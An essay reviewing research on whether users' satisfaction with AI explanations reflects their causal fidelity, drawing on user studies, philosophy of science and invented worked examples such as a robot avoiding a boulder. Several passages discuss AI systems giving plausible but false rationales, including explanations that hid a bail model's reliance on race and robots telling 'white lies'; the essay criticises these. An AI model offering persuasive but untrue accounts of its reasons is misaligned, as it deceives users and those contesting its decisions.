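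None of the ratings measured causal fidelity. The explanations originally came from real programs, but the researchers altered some of them to make their quality more varied, so those might no longer be true of any program.

Feasibility can even conflict with fidelity. Suppose a bank's model rejects a man's loan application because of his age. Telling him that he would have got the loan if he had been ten years younger is faithful, but he can't act on it. He may well prefer to be told that he would have got the loan if he had asked for less, even if the model would have rejected the smaller loan too. People who want to change a decision have good reason to value feasible advice only if it works, and the trust rating measures whether they believe it will.

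#### "If" and "because"

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual explanations with "causal" ones, using the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. "Causal" here refers to the form of the sentence and not to causal fidelity. An app judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and 127 participants received one of these kinds of feedback:

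| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If John had stopped at 3 units and not drunk a fourth, he would have been under the limit. |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. |
| Control | John is over the limit. |

The researchers calculated the verdicts with a standard formula. They wrote the counterfactual sentences by changing one feature, such as the number of units, until the verdict changed. The causal sentences named the same feature, so the two kinds were equally faithful. Participants predicted the verdict in 40 cases with feedback and 40 more without it, and then completed the questionnaires.

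| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied than the causal group (p = .002) and more trusting (p < .001), but did not predict significantly better (p = .245). Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation between subjective and objective measures. They worry that some explanations make people feel better about a system without teaching them anything.

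This is weaker evidence that satisfaction and accuracy diverge than it seems, because both measures favoured counterfactuals. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation for satisfaction and a quarter for accuracy, but the data are compatible with a real advantage in accuracy of up to about six percentage points. The participants also had a sensible reason to prefer counterfactuals, since the sentence with "if" shows that three units would have been acceptable, while the sentence with "because" doesn't indicate the limit.

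The control group's result is harder to explain, because people who received no reasons still gave their "explanations" 25.86 points, which was not significantly different from either other group. Apparently, people who have read only that John is over the limit can rate that statement as an explanation without objecting that it isn't one.

### When satisfied people do worse

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reviews research on whether users' opinions of a system match how well they perform with it. In a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred and trusted one decision-support interface although they performed better with another, so a designer who relied on their preference would have chosen the less effective one. Their trust ratings also failed to predict their performance.

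People's opinions can differ from their results outside AI too. Students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, probably because they mistook the effort for a lack of progress. But a meta-analysis of ordinary computer interfaces found that people's preferences usually matched their performance. For AI explanations, a recent meta-analysis by Haag, cited by Schuff and colleagues, found no significant difference between types of explanation in their effect on task performance. A clear preference for one type is therefore not much evidence that people will do better with it.

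#### Trusting an AI that is often wrong

In Pafla, Larson and Hancock's *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 people read short passages and decided whether an AI had correctly answered questions about them. Most received explanations, as text or highlighted words. The AI was right about four of the eight questions, but participants did not know this. The explanations always supported the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

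Participants accepted 95 per cent of the right answers but noticed only 52 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who judged the answers better tended to be less satisfied with the explanations (a correlation of −.25) and to trust the AI less (−.38). By the formula used earlier for the heatmap ratings, the less trusting of two random participants would judge better about 62 per cent of the time. One kind of computer-generated highlighting had the lowest scores for satisfaction and trust, yet people who used it judged the most answers correctly, though the differences in performance between the kinds of explanation were not significant.

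The negative correlations depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. In an invented example, a trusting reader accepts 97 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, while a sceptical reader accepts 90 per cent and 30 per cent.

| Accuracy of the AI | Trusting reader judges correctly | Sceptical reader judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.5% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 88.0% |

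When an AI is right nine times out of ten, readers who trust it do slightly better than those who don't. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their AI gave distrustful readers an advantage.

The causation may also run the other way. Participants rated their satisfaction and trust at the end, when those who had noticed several mistakes had good reason to think poorly of the AI. Their low ratings would then show good judgement. The satisfied participants are the greater concern, because many of them had presumably accepted wrong answers without knowing it.

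### Understanding that fades when someone tests it

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand things better than they do. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, such as crossbows and tides, and then to explain how these worked. Afterwards, people lowered their ratings. The illusion was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. One likely reason is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they also know how the parts work together.

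In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions, then repeated the study online with 107 crowd workers. Participants took the role of private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate.

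The shading represented Shapley values, which divide the difference between a model's average estimate and its estimate for one case among the facts about that case. Suppose that the average risk is 30 per cent and one borrower's is 50. A bad credit record might account for +25 points and a university degree for −5:

25 − 5 = 50 − 30 = 20

These values apply only to this borrower. The AI combined 100 decision trees, so a degree might matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Someone who has seen a few cases can easily infer a general rule from them that the AI doesn't follow.

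After the researchers tested how well participants understood the AI, the participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The explanations may still have been accurate, because people can draw a wrong general conclusion from accurate accounts of single cases. But the drop shows that the timing of a questionnaire matters, since people asked about satisfaction straight after an explanation are at their most confident. *Measures for explainable AI* also notes that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that putting their understanding into words can correct this.

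#### Feeling able to predict

Schuff and colleagues asked more directly about the feeling of understanding. They developed a questionnaire of six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and used it with 200 people. Participants saw a program label 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program's labels followed some odd patterns, such as marking "Wasn't good..." positive but "I do not like it!" negative. Participants then predicted its labels for new sentences.

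The questionnaire was highly consistent, with an alpha of 0.874, and the average rating was 5.39 out of 7. But the correlation between people's ratings and their correct predictions was only 0.05. With 200 participants, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.09 and 0.19, and even at the top of that range the ratings would be a poor guide to who can predict the program.

In an analysis that adjusted for trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program predicted it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people's sense of how well they can predict the program contains some real information. A designer would need to measure trust and the other factors too in order to extract it.

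People felt more able to predict the program when heatmaps, rather than bar charts, showed which words had mattered, but the format made no significant difference to their predictions. When the researchers added randomness to the program, predictions became significantly worse, but people's ratings of their ability to predict it did not fall significantly. Only 25 people saw each of the two random versions, so the study could have missed a small fall in the ratings.

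Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Everyone has an opinion about whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken theirs for knowledge of the program. In an earlier experiment with a program that classified made-up shapes, people had no such opinions, and the ratings did differ between groups as the researchers expected.

Felt predictability is closely related to satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues define as a feeling of understanding, but the two are not identical. On both scales, high consistency guarantees little about what people know. Shymanski and colleagues, who used similar questions in their pension study, found no clear difference in satisfaction between useful and empty explanations.

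### Testing the scale against the real cause

None of these studies compares satisfaction with causal fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation gives the real cause of the AI's behaviour. Users' correct predictions and good decisions are more objective measures than their ratings, but an explanation can improve both without giving the real cause. Baer and colleagues came closest with their displaced heatmaps, but they did not also vary how convincing the explanations looked.

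A proper validation would need systems whose behaviour has causes the researchers know, because they built the systems or can intervene on them. It would also need some true explanations that sound odd and some false ones that sound convincing, to separate fidelity from appeal. The boulder robot could be one of the systems. Researchers could train a second robot that moves right on the same map because of the boulder. For each robot, they would show one group the sentence about the boulder and another group the sentence about the old bonus. Each sentence would then be true of one robot and false of the other, with exactly the same wording.

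If participants see only this one move, fidelity can't affect their ratings, because the true and false versions of each sentence look identical. They also need to watch the robots on other maps, including some without the boulder. Researchers could vary the number of maps to find out how much experience people need before fidelity affects their satisfaction. Participants should complete the scale both before and after a test of their understanding. The researchers would have to repeat all this with many explanations and several kinds of system, since results from two sentences about a robot would reveal little about explanations in general.

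Suppose that, after ten maps, the average ratings per statement are as follows.

| What the robot displays | Robot that avoids the boulder | Robot drawn by the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| "There's a boulder ahead, so I'm going round it." | 4.2 (true) | 3.6 (false) |
| "I used to get a bonus over on the right, so I still go that way." | 3.0 (false) | 3.4 (true) |

The effect of fidelity is the average advantage that each sentence has when it is true:

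[(4.2 − 3.6) + (3.4 − 3.0)] ÷ 2 = 0.5

The effect of appeal is the average advantage of the boulder sentence, whichever robot displays it:

[(4.2 − 3.0) + (3.6 − 3.4)] ÷ 2 = 0.7

In this invented case, satisfaction does vary with fidelity, and a study that reported only the first result could call the scale valid. But for the robot drawn by the bonus, the false sentence still scores higher than the true one (3.6 against 3.4), so a designer who relied on the ratings would choose the false one.

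## Arguments for and against judging explanations by satisfaction

Choosing a popular false explanation over a less popular true one is a mistake only if explanations ought to be true. Some researchers think other qualities matter more, at least for some users. Their arguments concern what explanations are for, who receives them and how much truth any explanation can contain.

### An explanation that nobody accepts

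The simplest argument for satisfaction is practical:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to help someone understand a system or decide what to do about it.
2. It can't help people who reject it or can't follow it.
3. Satisfaction shows whether people accept and follow it.
4. Researchers should therefore judge explanations by satisfaction.

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) similarly treats "persuasibility" as one thing to evaluate and lists satisfaction and trust among the ways to measure it. It argues that asking users directly shows how useful an explanation is in practice. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues object to research that measures only fidelity, because people with different backgrounds understand the same explanation differently.

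The argument shows that users must accept an explanation for it to be useful, but not that acceptance is enough. Satisfaction is also an unreliable sign that people have understood an explanation. Students who read a written summary of the bottle-opening robot's actions trusted the robot least, but they predicted its next actions better than students who had no explanation.

An explanation can also take a form people like and still give the real cause. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people explain what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and another 382 people judge the explanations. The judges preferred explanations that gave a purpose over counterfactual ones. The researchers point out that a purpose can be a cause. For example, a self-driving car may stop for pedestrians because it has calculated that not stopping would be worse.

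### Users without training or time

Ehsan and colleagues defended human-like rationales in 2019 by pointing to the people who need them. Their reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. Non-experts may not understand an explanation that exposes a system's internal data.
2. People who work alongside a robot need explanations in real time.
3. A human-like reason is easy to understand and quick to generate.
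4. Such a reason therefore suits these people, even though it sacrifices an accurate view of the robot's decisions.

Non-experts do struggle with raw numbers, but they can understand a true reason given in plain words. "I used to get a bonus over on the right, so I still go that way" is no harder to understand than the sentence about the boulder. It is harder to produce, because someone first has to discover the forgotten bonus. Developers therefore often have to choose between an accurate explanation that takes research and a cheaper, invented one, which saves them money but leaves users with the risk.

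Time pressure is a better argument for rationales, since a network can write one immediately. But Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that robots in public places owe people an accurate account of what caused an action, what purpose it served and which norms the robot was following, because people nearby may have to act on that account at once. They describe a patrol robot near Los Angeles whose job was to tell people not to litter. During a fight, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons didn't do that, and the robot carried on with its rounds. A short statement of what the robot could do would have been quick and accurate.

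Arnold and colleagues want robots to choose their actions using explicit goals and norms that the robots can then report. This would remove much of the conflict between speed and accuracy, but only for robots built that way.

### The reasons people give one another

Another defence of rationales is that people accept plausible reasons from one another, as Ehsan and colleagues observed. If there are no grounds for holding machines to a stricter standard, a satisfying reason should be enough from a robot too.

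Miller's influential review of social-science research describes what people expect from one another's explanations. In Arnold and colleagues' summary, people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they generally find statistics ineffective as explanations. When they explain something, they select a few causes from many and adapt what they say to what the listener needs to understand. A complete list of a network's calculations would meet none of these expectations.

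None of this justifies inventing causes. A man who says he was late because of traffic can leave out that he ignored his alarm and couldn't find his shoes, but the traffic has to be real. Arnold and colleagues accept that every explanation must leave out most causes, but insist that it be accurate about the ones it names.

There are also reasons to hold machines to a stricter standard. People seem to know something about their own reasons that an onlooker doesn't, at least when choosing between homes or films. A listener also shares much of the speaker's knowledge of the world, so a plausible motive is often the real one. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that human explanations are the wrong standard for judging an AI system's explanations, because the system may decide in a very different way.

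The paper gives the example of an AI that tells bees from flies. A heatmap over a flower means little to a person, who would look at the insect. A caption that names the flower shows how the AI reached its answer, although the flower is a bad reason to call something a bee. People can therefore understand an AI system without finding its reasons sensible, and a developer who looks only for sensible reasons may miss such explanations.

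### Every usable explanation simplifies

No one could follow a complete account of a large neural network, so every usable explanation distorts it to some extent. This might seem to support judging explanations by satisfaction, because if all of them are false, designers might as well choose the one people like best.

Philosophers have discussed the problem mainly in reply to the opposite view, that distorted explanations are worthless. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the "rationalization objection". It is aimed at methods that explain a complex model with a second, simpler one:

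1. The simpler model doesn't work in the same way as the original.
2. It sometimes gives different answers.
3. An explanation with both these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. Such methods therefore don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision. Suppose a model rejects a loan application. LIME makes many copies of the application with altered details, such as the salary or total debt, and records the model's decision on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the details to these decisions, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The explanation consists of the details with the largest effect on this sum.

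Fleisher accepts that the two models work differently and sometimes disagree, but denies that this prevents understanding. Scientists often use false models. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount, falsely assumes that the molecules don't attract one another. Its predictions are still close to the truth in many conditions, and scientists know when they aren't.

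Fleisher gives three signs that a deliberate distortion is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake. The distortion makes the model simple enough to understand. It shows which factors make no important difference, as when LIME greys out the irrelevant parts of an image. It also leaves out some real causes so that people can focus on the ones that interest them.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least £30,000 or has £50,000 in savings. It rejects a woman who earns £29,000 and has £5,000 in savings. If LIME reports that her income mattered and her savings did not, that explanation is right for small changes in her finances but would be wrong if she inherited £60,000. She is more likely to get a small pay rise, so the simplification helps her.

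This defends simplification rather than satisfaction. Fleisher notes that philosophers agree understanding is more than the "aha" feeling. On his account, people understand a decision if they accept an explanation that contains information about its causes and they can use that information. LIME also gets its information by testing the model, whereas the network that generated the Frogger rationales had no access to the agent's learned values.

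Fleisher admits that explanation methods often give conflicting answers about which features mattered most, and that some fail when someone tries to fool them. He claims only that these methods can provide understanding in principle, and that researchers should judge them by the standards they apply to scientific models, such as whether the predictions are correct.

### Telling a simplification from a rationalisation

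Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also points out that science has not traditionally required strict truth, but shows that some distortions are unacceptable. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. RIVM later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. *SIDEs* observes that falsehood alone can't distinguish the nitrogen model from the ideal gas law, which also contains something false. One obvious difference is that the nitrogen model's falsehood affected the answer to a question people were using the model to settle.

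The boulder robot example suggests that, as a practical test, a simplified explanation should lead to correct predictions in the cases that matter to the user, including those where someone changes the supposed cause. The table repeats the scores on the ten altered maps and adds the result for the robot retrained without the bonus, which was that it moved up.

| Statement | Correct predictions on ten maps | Expected move after retraining |
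|---|---|---|
| "There's a boulder ahead, so I'm going round it." | 5 | Still right (wrong) |
| "I nearly always go right." | 8 | Still right (wrong) |
| "I used to get a bonus over on the right, so I go there unless something blocks the way." | 10 | No longer drawn to the right (correct) |

The last statement is a simplification. It leaves out the five action values, the discount factor and the whole learning process, but these omissions would not mislead someone about these cases. The sentence about the boulder is a rationalisation, and it does not even predict the next move correctly. "I nearly always go right" predicts fairly well but does not give a cause, so it stops predicting well as soon as someone changes the cause.

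Whether a statement is a good simplification also depends on the question. "I nearly always go right" is enough for someone who only needs to keep out of the robot's way on ordinary maps, but not for the engineer who has to repair it.

### How satisfaction selects for persuasion

The main argument against satisfaction concerns what happens when developers try to increase it:

1. Developers can raise satisfaction without making an explanation any truer.
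2. If they choose explanations by satisfaction, they will keep whatever raises it.
3. They will therefore tend to produce persuasive explanations, whether or not these are faithful.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which describe the model as accurately as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. Herman worries that researchers will make this trade without noticing. If explanations that agree with people's expectations get better results in user studies, researchers will publish those explanations and others will imitate them.

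Herman suggests making the trade explicit, with a term that penalises an explanation for departing from what users expect:

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

The sum runs over the cases in question. C, between 0 and 1, measures how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a developer adds this term to the squared difference between the explanation and the model. For a single case, the best explanation is then a weighted average:

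Explanation = (model's prediction + C × user's expectation) ÷ (1 + C)

If the model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 40 per cent and the user expects 20, the explanation will give 40 per cent when C is 0 and 30 per cent when C is 1. The 30 per cent figure will surprise the user less, but it is ten percentage points below the model's estimate. A developer who picks the highest-rated explanation may make a similar compromise without choosing a value for C.

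One reply is that "persuasive" is too broad a term. Herman counts any simplification as persuasive, including cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can read it, and nobody would call that manipulation. Another reply is that selecting explanations by satisfaction does harm only if the satisfying ones are less faithful than the alternatives. The experiments have more often found that people don't notice the difference between faithful and false explanations than that they prefer the false ones. But if users can't tell the difference, their ratings give developers no reason to spend money on fidelity, while better wording is cheap.

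### Spotting errors

Critics also argue that plausible explanations can lead people to make poor decisions. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* distinguishes local trust, which is trust in one particular answer, from global trust in the system as a whole. A plausible explanation raises local trust even when the answer is wrong. Once users discover the error, their global trust may collapse.

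The paper also proves that a person and an AI system can't together do better than both would alone if explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers. A simplified version shows why. Let A be the AI's accuracy, H the person's accuracy alone and p the chance that the person accepts the AI's answer. If acceptance has nothing to do with who is right:

Team accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × H

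This is an average of the two accuracies, so it can't be higher than the better one. The team gains only if people accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The table assumes an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time and a person who is right in 70 per cent of the cases they decide themselves.

| Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
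| Equally convincing for right and wrong answers | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Completely convincing every time | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| More convincing when the AI is right | 95% | 40% | 87% |

If a developer made every explanation as convincing as possible, the human-AI team would do no better than the AI alone. This assumes that people have no information besides the explanation. A doctor who knows which cases she is good at could still do better than the AI alone by ignoring it on those cases.

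This is a strong objection to making all explanations more convincing, but it doesn't prove that explanations must be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation when it was wrong, would meet the condition in the last row without being faithful. A good confidence figure could also meet it. The argument therefore supports calibrated trust rather than faithfulness.

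### Contesting a decision

The case for fidelity is stronger when someone has been harmed. Fleisher holds that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of an AI system are owed the reasons. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, but the real reason was something else, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation, even if she is satisfied with the one she got. She might spend a year trying to earn more and then be refused again.

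Fleisher adds that she must also be in a position to understand the reasons. The bank could test this without relying on her satisfaction, by asking her what she would have to change and checking whether she is right.

Arnold and colleagues make a similar point about robots that fail. A robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip, or it may have mistakenly believed that someone told it to let go. The two failures need different repairs, and people may judge them differently. An apology that suits either case could be very satisfying without telling the owner what to fix.

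### The feeling of having understood

Defenders of satisfaction can reply that people are not helpless. If an explanation satisfies them, perhaps that is because they have understood something. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues against relying on this feeling:

1. The feeling of understanding comes largely from overconfidence and hindsight.
2. Both of these occur with false explanations as well as true ones.
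3. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

Trout's evidence for overconfidence includes an experiment in which people named the more frequent causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent confidence, they were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

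Outcomes seem more predictable once people know them, an effect called hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various outcomes. Three to six months afterwards, 84 per cent showed the bias when they tried to recall their estimates. Users usually get explanations after the event, so someone who has just seen a robot move right, and is told it did so because of a boulder, may feel that the boulder made the move obvious.

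This feeling can mislead experts too. Trout mentions physicists and economists who were overconfident in their own fields, and Ptolemy, who thought it pointless to look for other causes once he had "established" that the earth was at the centre of the universe. True explanations can also produce the feeling, as natural selection did for Darwin, who found it a very satisfactory explanation. Trout worries that people tend to stop looking once they have the feeling.

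How much the feeling is worth depends on how often it occurs with each kind of explanation:

P(true | satisfied) = P(satisfied | true) × P(true) ÷ P(satisfied)

Suppose half of a system's explanations are true, and users are satisfied with 80 per cent of the true ones and 70 per cent of the false ones. The chance that a satisfying explanation is true is then 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance for any explanation. If users learned to reject more of the false ones, so that only 30 per cent satisfied them, the chance would rise to 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 73 per cent.

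This suggests, in reply to Trout, that people could learn to have the feeling at the right times. Trout mentions a study in which rigorous, specially prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, but objects that scientists don't normally get such feedback. AI developers could provide it, because they can run a system on as many practice cases as they like. But practice is not always enough. In the experiment with displaced heatmaps, many participants still believed after 20 rounds of feedback that they understood an AI whose pattern they couldn't describe.

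Satisfaction may be useful even if it is a poor test of truth. People who enjoy understanding things have a reason to keep asking why, and they may learn by explaining things to themselves. This is a reason to want people to seek explanations, but not to treat the most satisfying one as the best.

de Regt has replied to Trout with a defence of a more practical conception of understanding, which depends on context and is still relevant to knowledge. Even this dispute offers little support for satisfaction ratings. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two philosophers at opposite ends of a spectrum, but on a spectrum of views that identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions.

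### Measuring the explanation instead of the user

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that user studies of low-fidelity explanations risk confirmation bias. Researchers may set up a study in a way that confirms their explanation works, and a satisfied user then seems to prove them right. Rosenfeld proposes four measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion:

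- D, the difference in performance between the agent and the logic given as its explanation
- R, the number of rules in the explanation
- F, the number of features it uses
- S, its stability

R and F are penalties for complexity. With a penalty of 0.005 for each rule after the first, an explanation with five rules loses 4 × 0.005 = 0.02.

These measures would remove users' biases, but they can miss important differences between models. Rosenfeld treats two models as equivalent if D is zero, yet two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time could disagree on up to 10 per cent of cases if they made different mistakes. Shorter explanations also score better on R and F, and *Explaining Explanations* (2018), drawing on Herman, warns against human biases such as a preference for simple descriptions.

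The boulder robot could even get a nearly perfect score by displaying "I chose the move with the highest value." This is exactly how the robot acts, so D is zero. The explanation is a single rule, uses only five values (fewer than the seven or so features that Rosenfeld suggests might go unpenalised) and never changes. But the reader learns nothing from it. Some test with people is therefore necessary, but it can measure what they have learned rather than how satisfied they are. Rosenfeld allows for this, since the measures can also accompany user studies.

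### Fidelity first, satisfaction second

Many researchers take a position between the two sides. One option is to reject every explanation below a certain level of fidelity and use satisfaction to choose among the rest. Herman similarly proposes building a descriptive explanation first and then adapting it to the user. Because adapting the explanation can reduce its fidelity, developers would have to check fidelity again afterwards. *Explaining Explanations* suggests letting users ask for a more complete version, even if it is harder to understand.

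Satisfaction can still help choose among explanations that pass a faithfulness threshold, because many explanations can be about equally faithful. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* notes that there is room to vary an explanation once its truthfulness is high. But one of the studies it cites for this is the bail experiment, in which researchers used that room to hide a model's reliance on race. A threshold that only checks whether an explanation's verdicts match the model's could let similarly misleading explanations through.

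The test must therefore include changes to the supposed cause. If the threshold for the boulder robot were eight correct predictions out of ten, "I nearly always go right" would pass, and users might well find it the most satisfying explanation because it is so simple. It would fail if the test also covered the retrained robot.

### Different standards for different purposes

The standard could also depend on why someone wants the explanation. Zerilli (2022) limits his account to explanations meant to justify automated decisions. Rosenfeld would require fidelity, judged as pass or fail, for legal, ethical and safety purposes and for scientific discovery, but might accept less where the aim is to build trust or help people work with a system.

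An engineer debugging a system needs a cause that can be changed, and will accept an inelegant explanation to get it. Someone contesting a decision needs the reasons that actually led to it, in words they can understand. A friendly rationale may do no harm when a companion robot is chatting about a game. Arnold and colleagues make a similar allowance for the chess program AlphaZero, whose moves people can enjoy without any explanation from it.

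It seems strange to relax the standard when the purpose is to build trust. Critics worry about precisely those false explanations that build trust, and people who trust a system are likely to rely on it for other things. The purpose of an explanation can also change. Participants in the Frogger study imagined using a companion robot's rationale to repair its reasoning, which would turn an explanation designed for companionship into a debugging tool. A system that applies different standards for different purposes would have to find out what its user wants, or give the stricter kind of explanation whenever it can't tell.

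### Admitting that a reason is only a rationale

A designer could also keep the satisfying reason and label it honestly. The boulder robot might display: "A person making this move might say they were avoiding the boulder. I don't know whether that is why I did it."

Without such a label, a designer who knows that the reason is false is deceiving the user. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), a paper on robots that explain their plans, requires every explanation to be compatible with the model the robot used for planning. It acknowledges that without this requirement a robot could give explanations that are untrue according to its own model. The paper says this raises serious ethical concerns, but also describes white lies as a neglected subject for research.

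A label keeps the explanation from being a lie, but it doesn't supply the real cause, so it would not help a rejected loan applicant. Users may also stop reading the label after the first few times, and an overcautious developer could put it on every explanation, including the true ones. Users then couldn't use it to decide which explanations to believe.

Disclosure would also show what people's satisfaction depends on. Researchers could give two groups the same rationales and tell only one group that the rationales may not describe the robot's reasons. If the informed group were just as satisfied, people would probably be enjoying the company or the wording. If its ratings were much lower, the other group's satisfaction would have depended partly on believing that the rationales described the robot's reasons, which the designer knew might be false.
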